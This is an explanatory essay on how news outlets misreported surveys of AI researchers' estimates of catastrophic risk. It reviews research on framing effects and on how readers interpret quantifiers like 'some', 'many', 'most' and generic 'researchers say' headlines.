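The most common error in the 2023 coverage was a small one, dropping "or more" from "5% or more". Semafor's *Researchers think there's a 5% chance AI could wipe out humanity* reported that a majority thought there was a 5% chance, though many of them had given much higher figures. BroBible's *Largest Survey Of AI Researchers Sets The Chances Of AI Causing Human* made the same error and also turned the share into a head count, "over 1,500" researchers. That number probably comes from taking 58% of the 2,704 people who answered the general question, which gives roughly 1,570. The head count leaves out the more than 1,100 respondents who gave less than 5%.

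Other writers confused the statistics. IFLScience called the 5% a mean, but the mean on the direct questions was between 14% and 19%. IT Brew (2024) called it an average, which is defensible because a median is a kind of average, but most readers will think of the mean. Gizmodo opened with a 5% chance that AI "will become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity", but the median on the question about losing control was 10%. It also wrote that roughly half the optimists gave extinction a "non-zero" chance, when 48% of them had given extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. All of these mistakes made researchers sound less worried than their answers showed.

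Some wordings also overstate the alarm. DailyAI reproduced a post in which AI Impacts wrote that about a third to a half of researchers "give over 10%", but the shares it was summarising also include people who answered exactly 10%.

In the survey of language-processing researchers, 36% agreed only that a catastrophe on the scale of nuclear war was plausible. Improve the News wrote in its headline that 36% of researchers "fear" such a catastrophe, and one of the two opposing commentaries below it described "one-third of researchers" who "are warning" of one. Rounding 36% down to a third makes the group slightly smaller, but "fear" and "warning" attribute to its members a feeling and a public act that they were not asked about.

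The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 researchers and experts about the risk of AI causing extinction, or a comparable loss of control, before 2050. Omni's headline, *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* ("Researchers are divided over the risk of a possible AI catastrophe"), fits the results. The article's web address still contains the words "80 percent risk", presumably from an earlier version. That figure is the top of the 60% to 80% range given by three mathematics professors at one university, but the address presents it as the finding.

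The two largest errors make the results sound more reassuring than they are. In one, Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026), published on an obscure site, dropped the word "most" from the University College London result, so the share of researchers who worry most about catastrophe became the share who worry about it at all.

Decrypt, a cryptocurrency news site, mistook a probability for a share of people when it reported the 2023 median answer, a 5% chance of catastrophe, as "only around 5%" of researchers. Roughly 1,570 of the 2,778 respondents had given extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, eleven times the 140 or so worried researchers that Decrypt's wording implied. Semafor reported the worried share of the same researchers as 58%.

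## The worried third and the unworried two thirds

On the general question in ESPAI's 2023 round, 38% of researchers reached the 10% cut-off and 62% did not. Either figure implies the other, but readers may react differently to them. Psychologists have studied *attribute framing*, the practice of describing one property of a thing by its positive or its negative side, since the 1980s.

"A third are alarmed" and "two thirds are not" describe the same answers, as long as "not alarmed" means giving an answer below 10% rather than having no worries.

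### Three kinds of framing effect

Psychologists have used "framing" for several things. In *All Frames Are Not Created Equal*, Levin, Schneider and Gaeth (1998) sorted framing effects into attribute, risky-choice and goal framing.

In attribute framing, people judge a single thing by one property. Patients are more willing to accept a treatment when told its survival rate is 80% than when told its mortality rate is 20%, although the two rates describe the same results.

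In risky-choice framing, people choose between a sure outcome and a gamble. Sher and McKenzie, in *Framing Effects and Rationality*, illustrate it with a problem that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981. Experts expect a disease to kill 600 people. One programme will save 200 for certain, and the other has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Most people choose the certain programme. When the same programmes are described in terms of deaths, so that either 400 die for certain or there is a one-third chance that nobody dies, most people choose the gamble.

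Goal framing urges people to do something by mentioning either the benefit of doing it or the disadvantage of not doing it. For example, a leaflet can promote breast screening by stating that women who attend are more likely to find a tumour, or that women who don't attend are less likely to find one.

Results for one kind of framing don't always carry over to another. *How positive and negative frames influence the decisions of persons* (Levin, Gaeth and colleagues, 2001) found strong and almost identical attribute and risky-choice effects in the United States and Australia, but a goal-framing effect only in the United States. *The Advantages of Compliance or the Disadvantages of Noncompliance*, which pooled 165 results from 50,780 people, concluded that messages about losses are not generally more persuasive than messages about gains, so the disease problem doesn't show that bad news always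 persuades better.

"A third of AI researchers are alarmed" is attribute framing, because the reader judges one group by one property rather than choosing between options. If the writer then urges a pause in AI development, the writer is also using goal framing.

### The ground-beef experiment

In *How Consumers are Affected by the Framing of Attribute Information* (1988), Levin and Gaeth asked consumers to rate ground beef labelled either "75% lean" or "25% fat". Those who saw "75% lean" rated the beef more favourably. According to Coglode's *Framing*, a short secondary summary, 96 people took part, half with each label, and rated quality out of seven. Research Outside the Box (2010), a blog, adds that they also rated taste, greasiness and leanness, and that it made no difference whether they learned the label before or after eating.

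Tasting the meat weakened the effect of the label. Levin and Gaeth explained this with an averaging model, in which a person's rating is a weighted average of what the label suggests and what experience suggests. Suppose people who only read the label rate the beef 8 out of 10 when it says "75% lean" and 4 when it says "25% fat", a gap of four points. If they also taste the beef, find it worth 6, and give taste and label equal weight, their ratings become 7 and 5, a gap of two points. Newspaper readers have no experience of human extinction to average with the wording, so if the model is right, the wording may affect them more than the label affected people who tasted the beef.

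The property also has to matter to the person judging. In *Framing Effects with Differential Impact* (Braun, Gaeth and Levin, 1997), people tasted chocolate from a package marked either "20% fat" or "80% fat-free". Only the women, to whom fat content was particularly important, responded to the wording.

### How large is the effect?

Psychologists usually report framing effects as *d*, the difference between two groups' average ratings divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual ratings vary. Across 30 attribute-framing results published between 1997 and 2003, the average *d* was 0.26. If ratings follow a bell curve, the average person who saw the positive wording gave a higher rating than about 60% of those who saw the negative wording, compared with 50% if the wording had no effect.

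The results behind this average range from −0.60 to 2.03, and more than a quarter went in the opposite direction to what psychologists expect. Nearly all of them came from published papers, and journals tend to favour studies that find an effect, so the true average may be smaller.

Over the same years, the average was 0.44 for both risky-choice framing and goal framing. The goal-framing average counted differences in either direction as positive, which makes it larger than it would be if opposite results cancelled out.

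Estimated effects are larger when experimenters vary the wording of moral dilemmas. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* pooled 146 experiments with 49,564 participants and found an effect of d = 0.50 when different people saw different wordings. It also found signs of publication bias, and correcting for this made the effect smaller. Moral dilemmas are very different from survey results, so the 0.26 is the better guide to how the wording of a headline about a share might affect readers.

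### Two explanations

The older explanation is that wording works through associations. Levin (1987), in *Associative effects of information framing*, found that people had more favourable associations with buying ground beef when the label gave "percent lean" instead of "percent fat". On this account, a positive word calls up pleasant thoughts, which improve the person's impression of the beef and raise the rating, and the number plays little part.

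One possible explanation is *query theory*, which holds that a person who reads "lean" searches memory for good points before bad ones, and that the first search produces more. *The Role of Attention in Attribute Framing* (2018) concludes that attention and association both contribute to the framing effect. It reports that an explicit shift of attention eliminated the effect, while an implicit shift reduced it only moderately.

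The other explanation is that a speaker's choice of wording carries information. Speakers tend to name whichever part has risen above its *reference point*, the level that a speaker or reader treats as normal, and listeners draw inferences from that choice. McKenzie and Nelson (2003) found that people were more likely to call a cup "half empty" if it had started full, and that listeners who heard "half empty" were more likely to infer that it had started full.

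Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, extended this work. In one experiment, each participant rolled a die six times and described the result. Some dice had five white sides and one black side, and the others had the colours reversed. The experimenters had secretly weighted some dice to land mostly on the rare colour and others to land mostly on the common one. When three of the six rolls were black, 83% of participants reported the number of black rolls if the die had one black side, for which three is a lot, but only 36% did so if it had five, for which three is few.

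A listener who hears only the description can work backwards from it. Suppose the listener knows how people choose their words, and starts by thinking it equally likely that black is the rare colour or the common one. Hearing "black came up three times out of six" should raise the probability that black is the rare colour from 50% to

0.83 / (0.83 + 0.36) ≈ 70%.

Hearing "white came up three times out of six" should lower it to

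0.17 / (0.17 + 0.64) ≈ 21%.

The two wordings describe the same rolls, but a sensible listener draws different conclusions from them. The same is true whenever some condition makes speakers more likely to choose one wording over the other.

Listeners do draw such conclusions. In another experiment, Sher and McKenzie gave people a full glass and an empty one, and asked them to pour water from one to the other and then put a "half-full" or a "half-empty" cup on a marked spot. People who heard "half-empty" chose the glass that had started full more often than people who heard "half-full" did. Afterwards, the participants showed no sign of having guessed what the experiment was about.

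Similarly, a shopper who doesn't know how fatty ground beef usually is can infer from "25% fat" that 25% is more than normal, and so has a good reason to rate the beef lower.

Speakers also choose words by what stands out to them. Sher and McKenzie asked people to describe a research team to a supervisor after reading that it was either brilliant or hopeless. The team's record was the same either way, but people were much more likely to report its success rate if they had read that it was brilliant and its failure rate if they had read that it was hopeless. A listener could treat the choice of wording as an implicit recommendation.

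### Telling the explanations apart

Both explanations predict that people will prefer lean beef to fatty beef. To tell them apart, Leong, McKenzie and colleagues (2017), in *The Role of Inference in Attribute Framing Effects*, asked 414 students to imagine recruiting a basketball player for a college team. Unlike in the usual experiment, one group saw the framed sentence and a different group rated the player.

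Participants in one group read that an unusual player either "made 40%" or "missed 60%" of his shots, then rated his value from 0 to 10. The average rating was 4.93 for "made 40%" and 3.42 for "missed 60%", an ordinary framing effect (d = 0.81).

A different group read the same sentences and estimated how a typical player performs. Those who read "made 40%" estimated that a typical player makes 42% of his shots, and those who read "missed 60%" estimated 49%. The player therefore seemed closer to normal to people who had read about the shots he made.

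The experimenters then passed each estimate to a new participant as background information. These participants all read that the player made 40% and missed 60% of his shots, so no one-sided wording could influence them. Those given an estimate from a "made" reader still rated the player higher, at 5.50 against 4.46 (d = 0.40).

Inferences alone can therefore produce a framing effect, but it is less clear whether they produce all of it. The gap of 1.04 points is about 70% of the original 1.51, and although the two gaps did not differ significantly, the experiment was too small to show that they are equal. The link between wording and estimate was also fairly weak. Leong and colleagues had left out eight people who repeated the player's own figure as the typical one, and with those eight included the difference in estimates was no longer statistically significant. The new participants also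 received an exact figure for a typical player, whereas someone who reads "missed 60%" in a newspaper may form only a vague impression.

A second experiment tested whether knowledge weakens the effect, as it should if people use wording to fill gaps in what they know. The 364 online participants imagined scouting for a professional team and rated a potential recruit who "made 60%" or "missed 40%" of his free throws, a very poor record by professional standards. They then took a six-question basketball quiz. Leong and colleagues estimated a gap of 2.27 points between the two wordings for people who answered every question wrongly, and of only 0.56 for those who answered all six correctly. The same participants also rated a medical treatment described in terms of survival or death, and there the gap was about 2.4 points whatever their quiz score.

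Associations can't easily explain this. Basketball fans presumably know that "made" is good and "missed" is bad, so the words should affect them as much as anyone. But an unplanned analysis found the predicted pattern only among women, while men showed no framing effect at any level of knowledge. The result would be more convincing if it were replicated.

The evidence suggests that information is a large part of the explanation, and that associations and attention probably account for the rest. The dice are the strongest evidence that inference can work without emotion, because the "black" and "white" sides of a die are neither good nor bad.

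### Are framing effects irrational?

Many writers treat framing effects as proof that human judgment is irrational. *Framing Effects*, an encyclopedia entry, describes this as the common interpretation. For beef, the argument has five steps:

1. "This beef is 75% lean" and "this beef is 25% fat" are logically equivalent, meaning that if either is true, the other must be.
2. Whatever a person can infer from a statement, the person can also infer from a logically equivalent one.
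3. A shopper who reads one label therefore has the same information as a shopper who reads the other.
4. Shoppers with the same information and the same tastes should give the beef the same rating.
5. Experimenters assign labels at random, so the two groups have similar tastes, yet their average ratings differ.

The conclusion is that at least some shoppers rate the beef irrationally. Critics have attacked three of the steps.

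David Mandel (2014) objected to the claim of equivalence because a bare number can mean "at least" that number, as when someone with five pounds truthfully says they have the three pounds for a bus fare. Shoppers who read "75% lean" as "at least 75% lean" would expect 25% fat or less, while shoppers who read "25% fat" as "at least 25% fat" would expect 25% or more. The two labels then describe different beef, and preferring the lean one is reasonable. This can't explain every framing effect. Leong's final group read both percentages, which ruled out an "at least" reading, but their ratings still depended on the estimate they received.

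Sher and McKenzie dispute the third step. They accept that equivalent statements support the same inferences, but the shopper learns that someone chose to write "75% lean", which is not equivalent to someone choosing to write "25% fat". They propose that rational people need to respond identically only when the descriptions are *information equivalent*, meaning that a listener can infer nothing relevant to the decision from the speaker's choice of wording.

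This reply shows that a shift towards "75% lean" can be rational, but not that people shift by the right amount. It also applies better in a shop than in a laboratory, where a participant who realised that the experimenter had picked the label at random would have no reason to learn anything from it.

Sher, McKenzie and colleagues (2022) point out in *Rational Choice in Context* that the fourth step also assumes there is always a well-defined best response. If someone has no settled view of how dangerous AI is, ratings of 5 and 6 may both be reasonable, so a person who gives 5 after one headline and 6 after another has not necessarily made a mistake.

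Philosophers have also debated where the extra information comes from. Fisher (2020) examines the claim that different frames convey different reference points through what a speaker's choice of frame suggests, not through the literal meaning of the words. *On glasses half full or half empty* traces framing effects to presuppositions, which a sentence takes for granted, and to *implicatures*, which a listener infers although the words do not state them. It supports changing the rule so that two descriptions count as equivalent only if they also keep the implicit information that matters to the decision. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe that popular accounts of human irrationality still overlook this kind of inference.

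### What the explanations predict for AI researchers

If speakers name the part that exceeds their reference point, two honest journalists could report the 38% differently. One who remembers that the share was 48% in 2022 would notice that the group below the cut-off had grown from 52% to 62%, and would tend to write that most researchers are not alarmed. Another, who had assumed that hardly any scientists fear a catastrophe from their own field, would find 38% surprisingly high and would tend to write that more than a third are alarmed.

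Readers should infer from the wording how much alarm the writer expected. "A third are alarmed" suggests that the writer expected less, and "two thirds are not alarmed" suggests that the writer expected more. The first wording should therefore leave readers more worried about AI. A simpler explanation, based on word associations, predicts the same result, because "alarmed" is an unpleasant word that can make AI itself seem unpleasant.

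The explanations come apart when the wording or the reader's knowledge changes:

| Change | If associations cause the effect | If inferences cause it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Two thirds are calm" replaces "two thirds are not alarmed" | Larger effect, because "not alarmed" still contains an alarming word | Little change |
| "Gave at least 10%" and "gave less than 10%" replace the emotional words | Much smaller effect | Little change |
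| The article gives the share from an earlier survey | Little change | Much smaller effect |
| Readers learn that the writer tossed a coin to decide which group to mention | Little change | No effect |

Knowing about AI in general may not protect a reader from the effect of framing. Doctors and medical students respond to the framing of treatment results, and Leong and colleagues argue that expertise helps only when it includes knowledge of the particular quantity. A software engineer who has never seen a survey of AI researchers has no better idea than anyone else of what share to expect. But a reader who is sure that the normal share is close to zero will find a third shocking whether the headline mentions the worried third or the unworried two thirds, just as basketball fans could see that 60% was a poor record under either description.

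Mandel's point affects the two wordings differently. On ESPAI's four extinction questions in 2023, between 38% and 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance. Someone who reads "a third are alarmed" as "at least a third" is therefore right on all four questions, while someone who reads "two thirds are not" as "at least two thirds are not" is wrong on all four, even if every answer below 10% counts as "not alarmed".

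None of these experiments used a share of experts, so results about beef or basketball may not carry over to AI researchers. Shoppers judge the same thing that the label describes, whereas a headline about researchers describes a group of people and the reader is forming an opinion about a technology. Someone could conclude from "a third are alarmed" that AI researchers are unusually nervous, without becoming more worried about AI.

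Leong's design would allow a direct test. People in one group would each read either "a third are alarmed" or "two thirds are not", then estimate what share of scientists in a typical field fear that their work could cause a catastrophe. A second group would read both shares and one of those estimates, then rate the danger from AI. If the ratings depended on which sentence the estimate came from, inferences about what is normal would be enough to change readers' opinions. If the estimates differed but the ratings did not, readers would be learning something about researchers without applying it to AI.

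### Which speaker do people trust?

Gideon Keren (2007) had people compare two butchers, one who advertised ground beef as 75% lean and one who advertised it as 25% fat. People tended to prefer buying from the butcher who mentioned the lean but to trust the one who mentioned the fat, probably because a seller who volunteers a drawback seems honest.

An AI company's chief executive might gain trust by mentioning the alarmed third, and a campaigner for a pause might gain it by mentioning the other two thirds. A campaigner who mentioned only the alarmed third might worry readers without earning their trust. Keren's result with butchers makes this plausible by analogy, but readers know that a butcher wants to sell beef and may not know what a headline writer wants.

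People's choice of words can reveal which option they prefer. In preliminary work on the disease problem, Sher and McKenzie gave participants full descriptions of both programmes, asked which they preferred, and then had them describe the programmes to a committee. Of those who preferred the certain programme, 81% described it by the lives it would save, compared with 48% of those who preferred the gamble. A committee member could have guessed something about the speaker's opinion from the wording, but would have learned nothing new about the disease.

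Listeners can also stop relying on the wording. When experimenters gave speakers and listeners conflicting interests, speakers no longer chose frames consistently, and listeners no longer drew different conclusions from them. If readers of news about AI behave similarly, "a third are alarmed" should influence them less in a campaign group's press release than in a news report, provided they notice who wrote it. If the wording influences readers through associations instead, knowing the source would not protect them, because "alarmed" is the same unpleasant word whoever writes it.

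## How many is "many"? Readings of "some", "many" and "most"

A headline writer can also leave out the number and write "some researchers", "many experts" or "most experts". Linguists call such words *quantifiers*. "Some" and "most" have exact textbook definitions, while "many" and "few" are *vague quantifiers*, which give an amount without a number.

### The definitions

Suppose that N researchers answered a survey and n of them are alarmed. The standard definitions, as van Tiel, Franke and Sauerland, in *Probabilistic pragmatics explains gradience and focality in natural language quantification*, give them, are:

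- "Some researchers are alarmed" is true if n is at least 1.
- "Most researchers are alarmed" is true if n is greater than N − n, so that the alarmed outnumber the rest.
- "All researchers are alarmed" is true if n equals N.

By these definitions, "some" is true if anywhere from one researcher to all of them are alarmed, and "most" is true if more than half are.

"Many" is harder to define. The linguist Barbara Partee argued in 1989 that it has two readings. On the *count reading*, "many researchers are alarmed" is true if the number of alarmed researchers is at least some number x. On the *proportion reading*, it is true if the share of researchers who are alarmed is at least some fraction k. "Few" has the same two readings, but with x and k as maximums. *How many manys?*, by Schöller and Franke, starts from Partee's distinction. She left x and k open, so her definitions alone can't settle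 whether 38% of researchers is "many".

### The percentages readers have in mind

Haigh, Birch and Pollet (2020), in *Does ‘Scientists believe…’ imply ‘All scientists believe...’?*, showed 351 English speakers 18 unfinished phrases, such as "Some experts agree…" and "Researchers think…". For each one, participants moved a slider between "no experts" and "all experts" to estimate how many experts it referred to.

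| Wording | Average estimate |
| --- | --- |
| "Few scientists…" and similar | 17.7% |
| "Some scientists…" | 32.1% |
| "Scientists…" with no quantifier | 53.8% |
| "Many scientists…" | 59.3% |

Readings of "some" and "many" are 27 points apart, although a writer could defend either word if 38% of researchers are alarmed. Readings of phrases with no quantifier were only about five points below those of "many".

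Readers' estimates varied widely. The standard deviation for the phrases without a quantifier was 25.6 points, and individual readers' averages ran from 2% to 100%. Readers who gave a high figure for "scientists say" usually gave a high one for "experts think" too, so the variation came mostly from differences between readers and hardly at all from the choice of noun or verb.

The phrases ended before naming a topic, and Haigh and colleagues expect the estimates to change when one is given. For example, readers would presumably take "Scientists believe the Earth is flat" to mean very few scientists.

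### "Some" and "not all"

"Some researchers are alarmed" is literally true even if every researcher is alarmed, but most readers infer that not all of them are. The philosopher Paul Grice (1975) explained inferences like this by assuming that speakers try to be as informative as the conversation requires. A reader can reason that a helpful writer who knew that all researchers were alarmed would have written "all", which is more informative, so probably not all of them are. This conclusion is an implicature, and a writer can cancel it without contradiction, as in "some researchers are alarmed, in fact all of them are".

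In an experiment with 968 people, 93.8% of those who read "some experts" with a verb such as "believe" chose "some but not all experts" as the best paraphrase. The median answers for the lowest and highest percentage that the phrase could refer to were 2% and 50%. "Some" therefore suggested less than a majority to a typical reader.

How natural "some" sounds depends on the amount and on the other words available. Judith Degen and Michael Tanenhaus (2015) showed people a machine holding 13 gumballs, let a number of them drop, and asked how natural sentences such as "You got some of the gumballs" sounded. "Some" sounded most natural for six to eight gumballs and less natural for one to three, or for all 13. When people also judged sentences with exact numbers, "some" sounded less natural for the small amounts but not for the middle ones. Six to eight out of 13 is about half, well above the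 one-third that the average reader of "some scientists" had in mind. People apparently accept "some" for larger amounts than they would guess when they hear it.

Van Tiel and colleagues studied how speakers choose among quantity words. Each of 600 people described 10 pictures, each showing 432 red and black circles, by filling the gap in "___ of the circles are red", preferably without numbers. People used each word most often for one range of amounts and gradually less often on either side of it, even though a word like "some" is true of every picture with a red circle.

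This pattern has two possible explanations. Perhaps each word has a typical amount, such as 75% for "most", and becomes less true as the actual amount gets further from it. Or perhaps the sharp definitions are correct, and speakers judge amounts by eye and choose the true word that will best help a listener guess the amount. If 400 of the 432 circles are red, "some" is true but "almost all" is more helpful.

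A model that assumes words have sharp definitions and speakers try to be helpful best predicted new descriptions by another 200 people. A further 200 people rated how well descriptions fitted the pictures, and this model's were the only generated descriptions they did not rate significantly below human ones. The differences in ratings were tiny, so the predictions are better evidence.

Similarly, if 51% of researchers are alarmed, "some researchers are alarmed" is true, but a reader who expects the writer to be helpful will infer that "most" would be false.

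### Why "most" suggests more than a bare majority

"Most researchers" and "more than half of researchers" should be equivalent, because a group outnumbers the rest exactly when it is more than half of the total. But the linguists Mira Ariel (2004) and Stephanie Solt (2016) both presented evidence that people often take "most" to mean considerably more than half.

Solt explains the difference between "more than half" and "most" by what a speaker has to measure. "More than half" compares the alarmed group with an exact midpoint, which requires a count or a good estimate. "Most" compares the alarmed group with everyone else, which people can do at a glance as long as one group is noticeably bigger. "Most" therefore sounds natural for a clear majority but odd for one too small to see without counting.

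If the stronger reading of "most" were only an implicature, it should tend to disappear where implicatures usually do, such as after "if". In two experiments that tested this, it remained, which suggests that it is part of the word's meaning. "Most researchers are alarmed" would then be false, or at least doubtful, if 51% were alarmed, rather than true but misleading.

### "Many" depends on what people expected

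Schöller and Franke (2015) observe in *Semantic values as latent parameters* that a man with "many children" probably has four to seven, but nobody would think that a professional basketball team with "many points" had scored seven. Psychologists including Pepper and Prytulak (1974) and Moxey and Sanford (1993) have described how people's expectations shift the amounts they attach to quantifiers. For example, people give a higher estimate for the same quantifier when it describes how many people find Miss Sweden attractive than when it describes earthquakes in California in 1951.

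Schöller and Franke measured this shift for "many" as a proportion. They gave 160 people short stories and asked them to guess how many "many" meant. In one story, there were 12 muffins on a kitchen table, and Ed, who arrived either hungry or full, "ate many muffins". Across 16 such stories, guesses averaged 73% of the total when the story led people to expect a lot and 58% when it led them to expect little.

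Herbert Clark, and later Tim Fernando and Hans Kamp, proposed that "many" has one fixed meaning relative to expectations. A word that meant something different in every situation would be very hard to learn. On this account, a person has a rough idea of how likely each amount is, and "many" begins where the probabilities, added up from the smallest amount, pass a fixed threshold.

Suppose the threshold is 83%. Anna expects AI researchers to be calm about catastrophe, and Ben expects them to be worried:

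| Possible alarmed share | 5% | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anna's probability for it | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Anna's running total | 40% | 70% | 90% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Ben's probability for it | 0% | 0% | 20% | 40% | 30% | 10% |
| Ben's running total | 0% | 0% | 20% | 60% | 90% | 100% |

Anna's total passes 83% at a share of 20%, and Ben's passes it at 60%. So Anna would call 38% of researchers "many" and Ben would not, even though they agree on what the word means.

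Testing the proposal requires measuring people's expectations separately from their use of the word. *few and many* (2015) describes a test in 15 contexts, with 60 people interpreting sentences and 350 rating them. For the muffin stories, Schöller and Franke had new participants rate how likely each number of muffins was before anyone mentioned "many". The best-fitting threshold was 83% for proportions like these and 69% for counts, such as the number of burgers a man ate in a month.

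Schöller and Franke then compared a single threshold for all 34 contexts with a separate threshold for each. The separate thresholds fitted better, scoring 1,881 against 2,061 (lower is better). They still consider a single threshold plausible, because the scores differ by less than 10% and nobody could learn a new threshold for every situation. The argument about learning is reasonable, but the score already includes a penalty for extra thresholds, and statisticians usually treat even a 10-point gap as large. The experiments give stronger support to the idea that "many" means "more than expected" than to any fixed rule for how much more.

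### A large number or a large share?

On the count reading, "many researchers" can be true of a small minority. In the University College London survey, 3.4% of 3,718 replies mentioned existential risk, or about 126 replies. A writer could defend "many researchers named existential risk" as a count, though hardly as a proportion. Similarly, the 38% of ESPAI respondents who reached the 10% cut-off in 2023 were about a thousand people.

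"Many of the researchers surveyed" refers to a definite group, so it should mean a large part of that group, which would rule out the count reading. In the muffin experiment, however, "many of the muffins" and "many muffins" produced much the same estimates, perhaps because everyone knew how many muffins there were. Newspaper readers usually don't know how many researchers were surveyed, so giving the total ("many of the 2,778 researchers surveyed") would help them more than adding the word "of".

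The size of the group also matters for "some". People who read "some people are male" estimate that about 37% are male if the group has 12 members and about 27% if it has ten thousand.

The linguist Penka discusses a reading of "many" found in the sentence "Many Scandinavians have won the Nobel Prize in literature". Of 81 winners, 14 came from Scandinavia. The sentence sounds true because Scandinavians make up a surprisingly large part of the winners. Neither a plain count nor a share of the group named would explain this, since 14 is not a large number and the winners are a tiny share of all Scandinavians.

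"Many AI researchers signed the letter" can be true in the same way. If 60 of a letter's 100 signatories are AI researchers, they make up a large share of the signatories but could still be fewer than one in a hundred AI researchers. A reader who takes the sentence as evidence of opinion in the field has mistaken the share of signatories who are researchers for the share of researchers who signed.

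### "Experts warn" and "researchers say"

Headlines often have no quantifier. Semafor's headline for the 2023 survey began "Researchers think", and Gizmodo's began "Researchers Say". Linguists call such sentences *generics*. People accept the generic "Ducks lay eggs" although male ducks lay none.

People need little evidence to accept a generic statement but draw strong conclusions from it. Andrei Cimpian and colleagues (2010) asked people about imaginary animals called lorches. Many accepted "Lorches have purple feathers" after learning that only 10% of lorches had them. People who read the sentence without a figure estimated, on average, that 96% had them. A journalist can likewise defend "researchers warn of extinction" by pointing to a few researchers, while readers imagine a large majority.

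The effect is weaker for experts than for invented animals. In Haigh and colleagues' first study, the average estimate for each phrase was between 50% and 57%, whether the subject was "scientists", "experts" or "researchers". In their second study, with 182 people and a longer list that included "agree", the average was about 61%. It also tested whether readers first think of all experts and then lower their estimate on reflection. People had three seconds to answer while holding a pattern in memory, then as long as they liked to revise. The average rose by one point when they revised, so more careful reading is unlikely to correct the impression.

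In the experiment that gave the 2% to 50% range for "some experts", the median range for "experts" was 10% to 90%. A third of those who read "experts" without "some" thought it could refer to every expert.

Another experiment tested when people would choose such a headline themselves. Experimenters told 2,068 people about a dead whale on a beach and gave the percentage of experts, which varied from 5% to 100%, who believed a ship had hit it. People then chose between the headlines "Experts believe" and "Some experts believe". "Experts believe" first won a majority when 70% of the experts agreed. In a follow-up with about 300 people at each percentage, instead of about 100, the preference was clear only at 80% and above. None of the shares of alarmed researchers in ESPAI comes near that level.

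Putting a claim in the past tense may not make it sound much less general. Clelland and Haigh (2025), in *Generic Language in the Communication of Health Research*, compared health headlines such as "Exercise helps teens" with versions in the past tense and versions about "some teens". People rated the findings as slightly less general when the headline included "some", but the past tense made no difference. These headlines were about the effects of exercise rather than the opinions of experts, so the result only hints that readers would take "researchers warned" to mean as many people as "researchers warn".

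### A third and a bare majority

Suppose one survey finds that 33% of researchers are alarmed and another finds 51%. The estimates in this table are the averages that Haigh and colleagues found for phrases without a topic:

| Wording | If the share is 33% | If the share is 51% | Average reader's estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Few researchers" | Natural only to someone who expected far more | Misleading on almost any expectation | 18% |
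| "Some researchers" | True and natural | True, but suggests a minority | 32% |
| "Researchers" | Defensible, but suggests a majority | Defensible, though people prefer it for 70% or more | 54% to 61% |
| "Many researchers" | True as a count; as a proportion it depends on expectations | True as a count, and for most readers as a proportion | 59% |
| "Most researchers" | False | True by the textbook definition, but suggests a clear majority | No average reported |

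"Some researchers" is the best of these wordings for the 33% share, because the average reader would take it to mean almost the right number. With "many researchers", the average reader would overestimate the share by 26 points and think it was a majority.

None of the words accurately conveys the 51% share. "Some" would lead the average reader to a figure 19 points too low, and "many" to one eight points too high. "Researchers" comes closest on average, but only because readers' estimates vary widely and the high and low ones happen to cancel out.

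"Most" can also mislead when the share comes from a sample. In ESPAI's 2024 round, 51% of 1,489 answers reached the 10% cut-off, a majority of roughly 30 people. Even if the respondents were a random sample of AI researchers, the true share could easily be two points lower, so we can't conclude from this result that most researchers in the field would answer the same way. "About half" is more accurate than any of the vague wordings and just as short.

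### Are vague words more honest?

Writers have a good reason to avoid exact figures. The alarmed share in 2023 depended on the question, so a headline with "38%" would suggest more precision than the survey offers. "Many researchers" avoids this problem and will probably remain defensible if the share shifts by a few points in the next survey. It also suits writers who know the amount only roughly, like the people who described hundreds of circles without counting them.

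But readers' interpretations vary far more than the survey results do. The four shares from 2023 lie within 13 points of each other, while readers' estimates for "scientists say" ran from 2% to 100%. A writer can state the uncertainty in the survey results as a range, such as "between 38% and 51%, depending on the question".

Readers could learn what a particular writer means by "many". Yildirim and colleagues (2013) found that listeners adjust when a speaker keeps using "some" where others would use "many". If a newspaper always used "many" for shares between 35% and 50%, its regular readers might come to expect that, but someone who sees only one headline on social media couldn't learn it.

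Readers therefore have to rely on their own expectations. If Anna and Ben both read that "many AI researchers are alarmed", Anna may think of 20% and Ben of 60%, and each will find the headline consistent with what they already believed. If they read "38%" instead, Anna learns that more researchers are alarmed than she thought, and Ben may learn that fewer are.

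## "Only a third" and "as many as a third"

Two expressions can convey the same amount and still lead a reader towards opposite conclusions. In *Complement set focus after positive quantifiers* (Poirier, Upadhyay and Klin, 2025), people asked what percentage "few" and "a few" suggest gave averages of 13% and 15%. Yet "a few AI researchers are alarmed" sounds like the start of a warning, and "few AI researchers are alarmed" like the start of a reassurance.

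### Who "they" are

In 1987 the psychologists Linda Moxey and Anthony Sanford gave people a sentence such as "A few of the MPs attended the meeting", followed by the word "They", and asked them to continue the text. "They" could mean the MPs who went or the MPs who stayed away, so each continuation showed which group its writer had in mind. Paterson (1996), in *The time course of processing of natural language quantification*, reports the results:

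| Opening words | About those who attended | About those who did not | Other |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "A few of the MPs" | 95% | 0% | 5% |
| "Only a few of the MPs" | 95% | 5% | 0% |
| "Few of the MPs" | 35% | 62.5% | 2.5% |

The continuations also differed in content. After "a few", people mostly carried the story forward, for example by describing what the MPs discussed. After "few", they tended to explain why the absent MPs had not come, perhaps because they expected a boring meeting. A reader of "few researchers are alarmed" may start thinking of reasons for calm, although the survey results included none.

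Wording can reverse the judgment of an event. *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* cites Moxey and Sanford's example of a crash, where it is natural to call it terrible that "a few passengers" died but good that "few passengers" died.

Logic explains part of the difference. If few researchers are alarmed, then few are very alarmed, because the very alarmed are only some of the alarmed. If a few researchers are very alarmed, then a few are alarmed. "Few" therefore puts an upper limit on the size of the group, which can lead readers to ask why there were not more, while "a few" puts a lower limit on it.

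Moxey and Sanford later explained the effect by proposing that "few" conveys both that the amount is small and that someone expected more. Readers notice the shortfall and look for reasons for it in the people who are missing.

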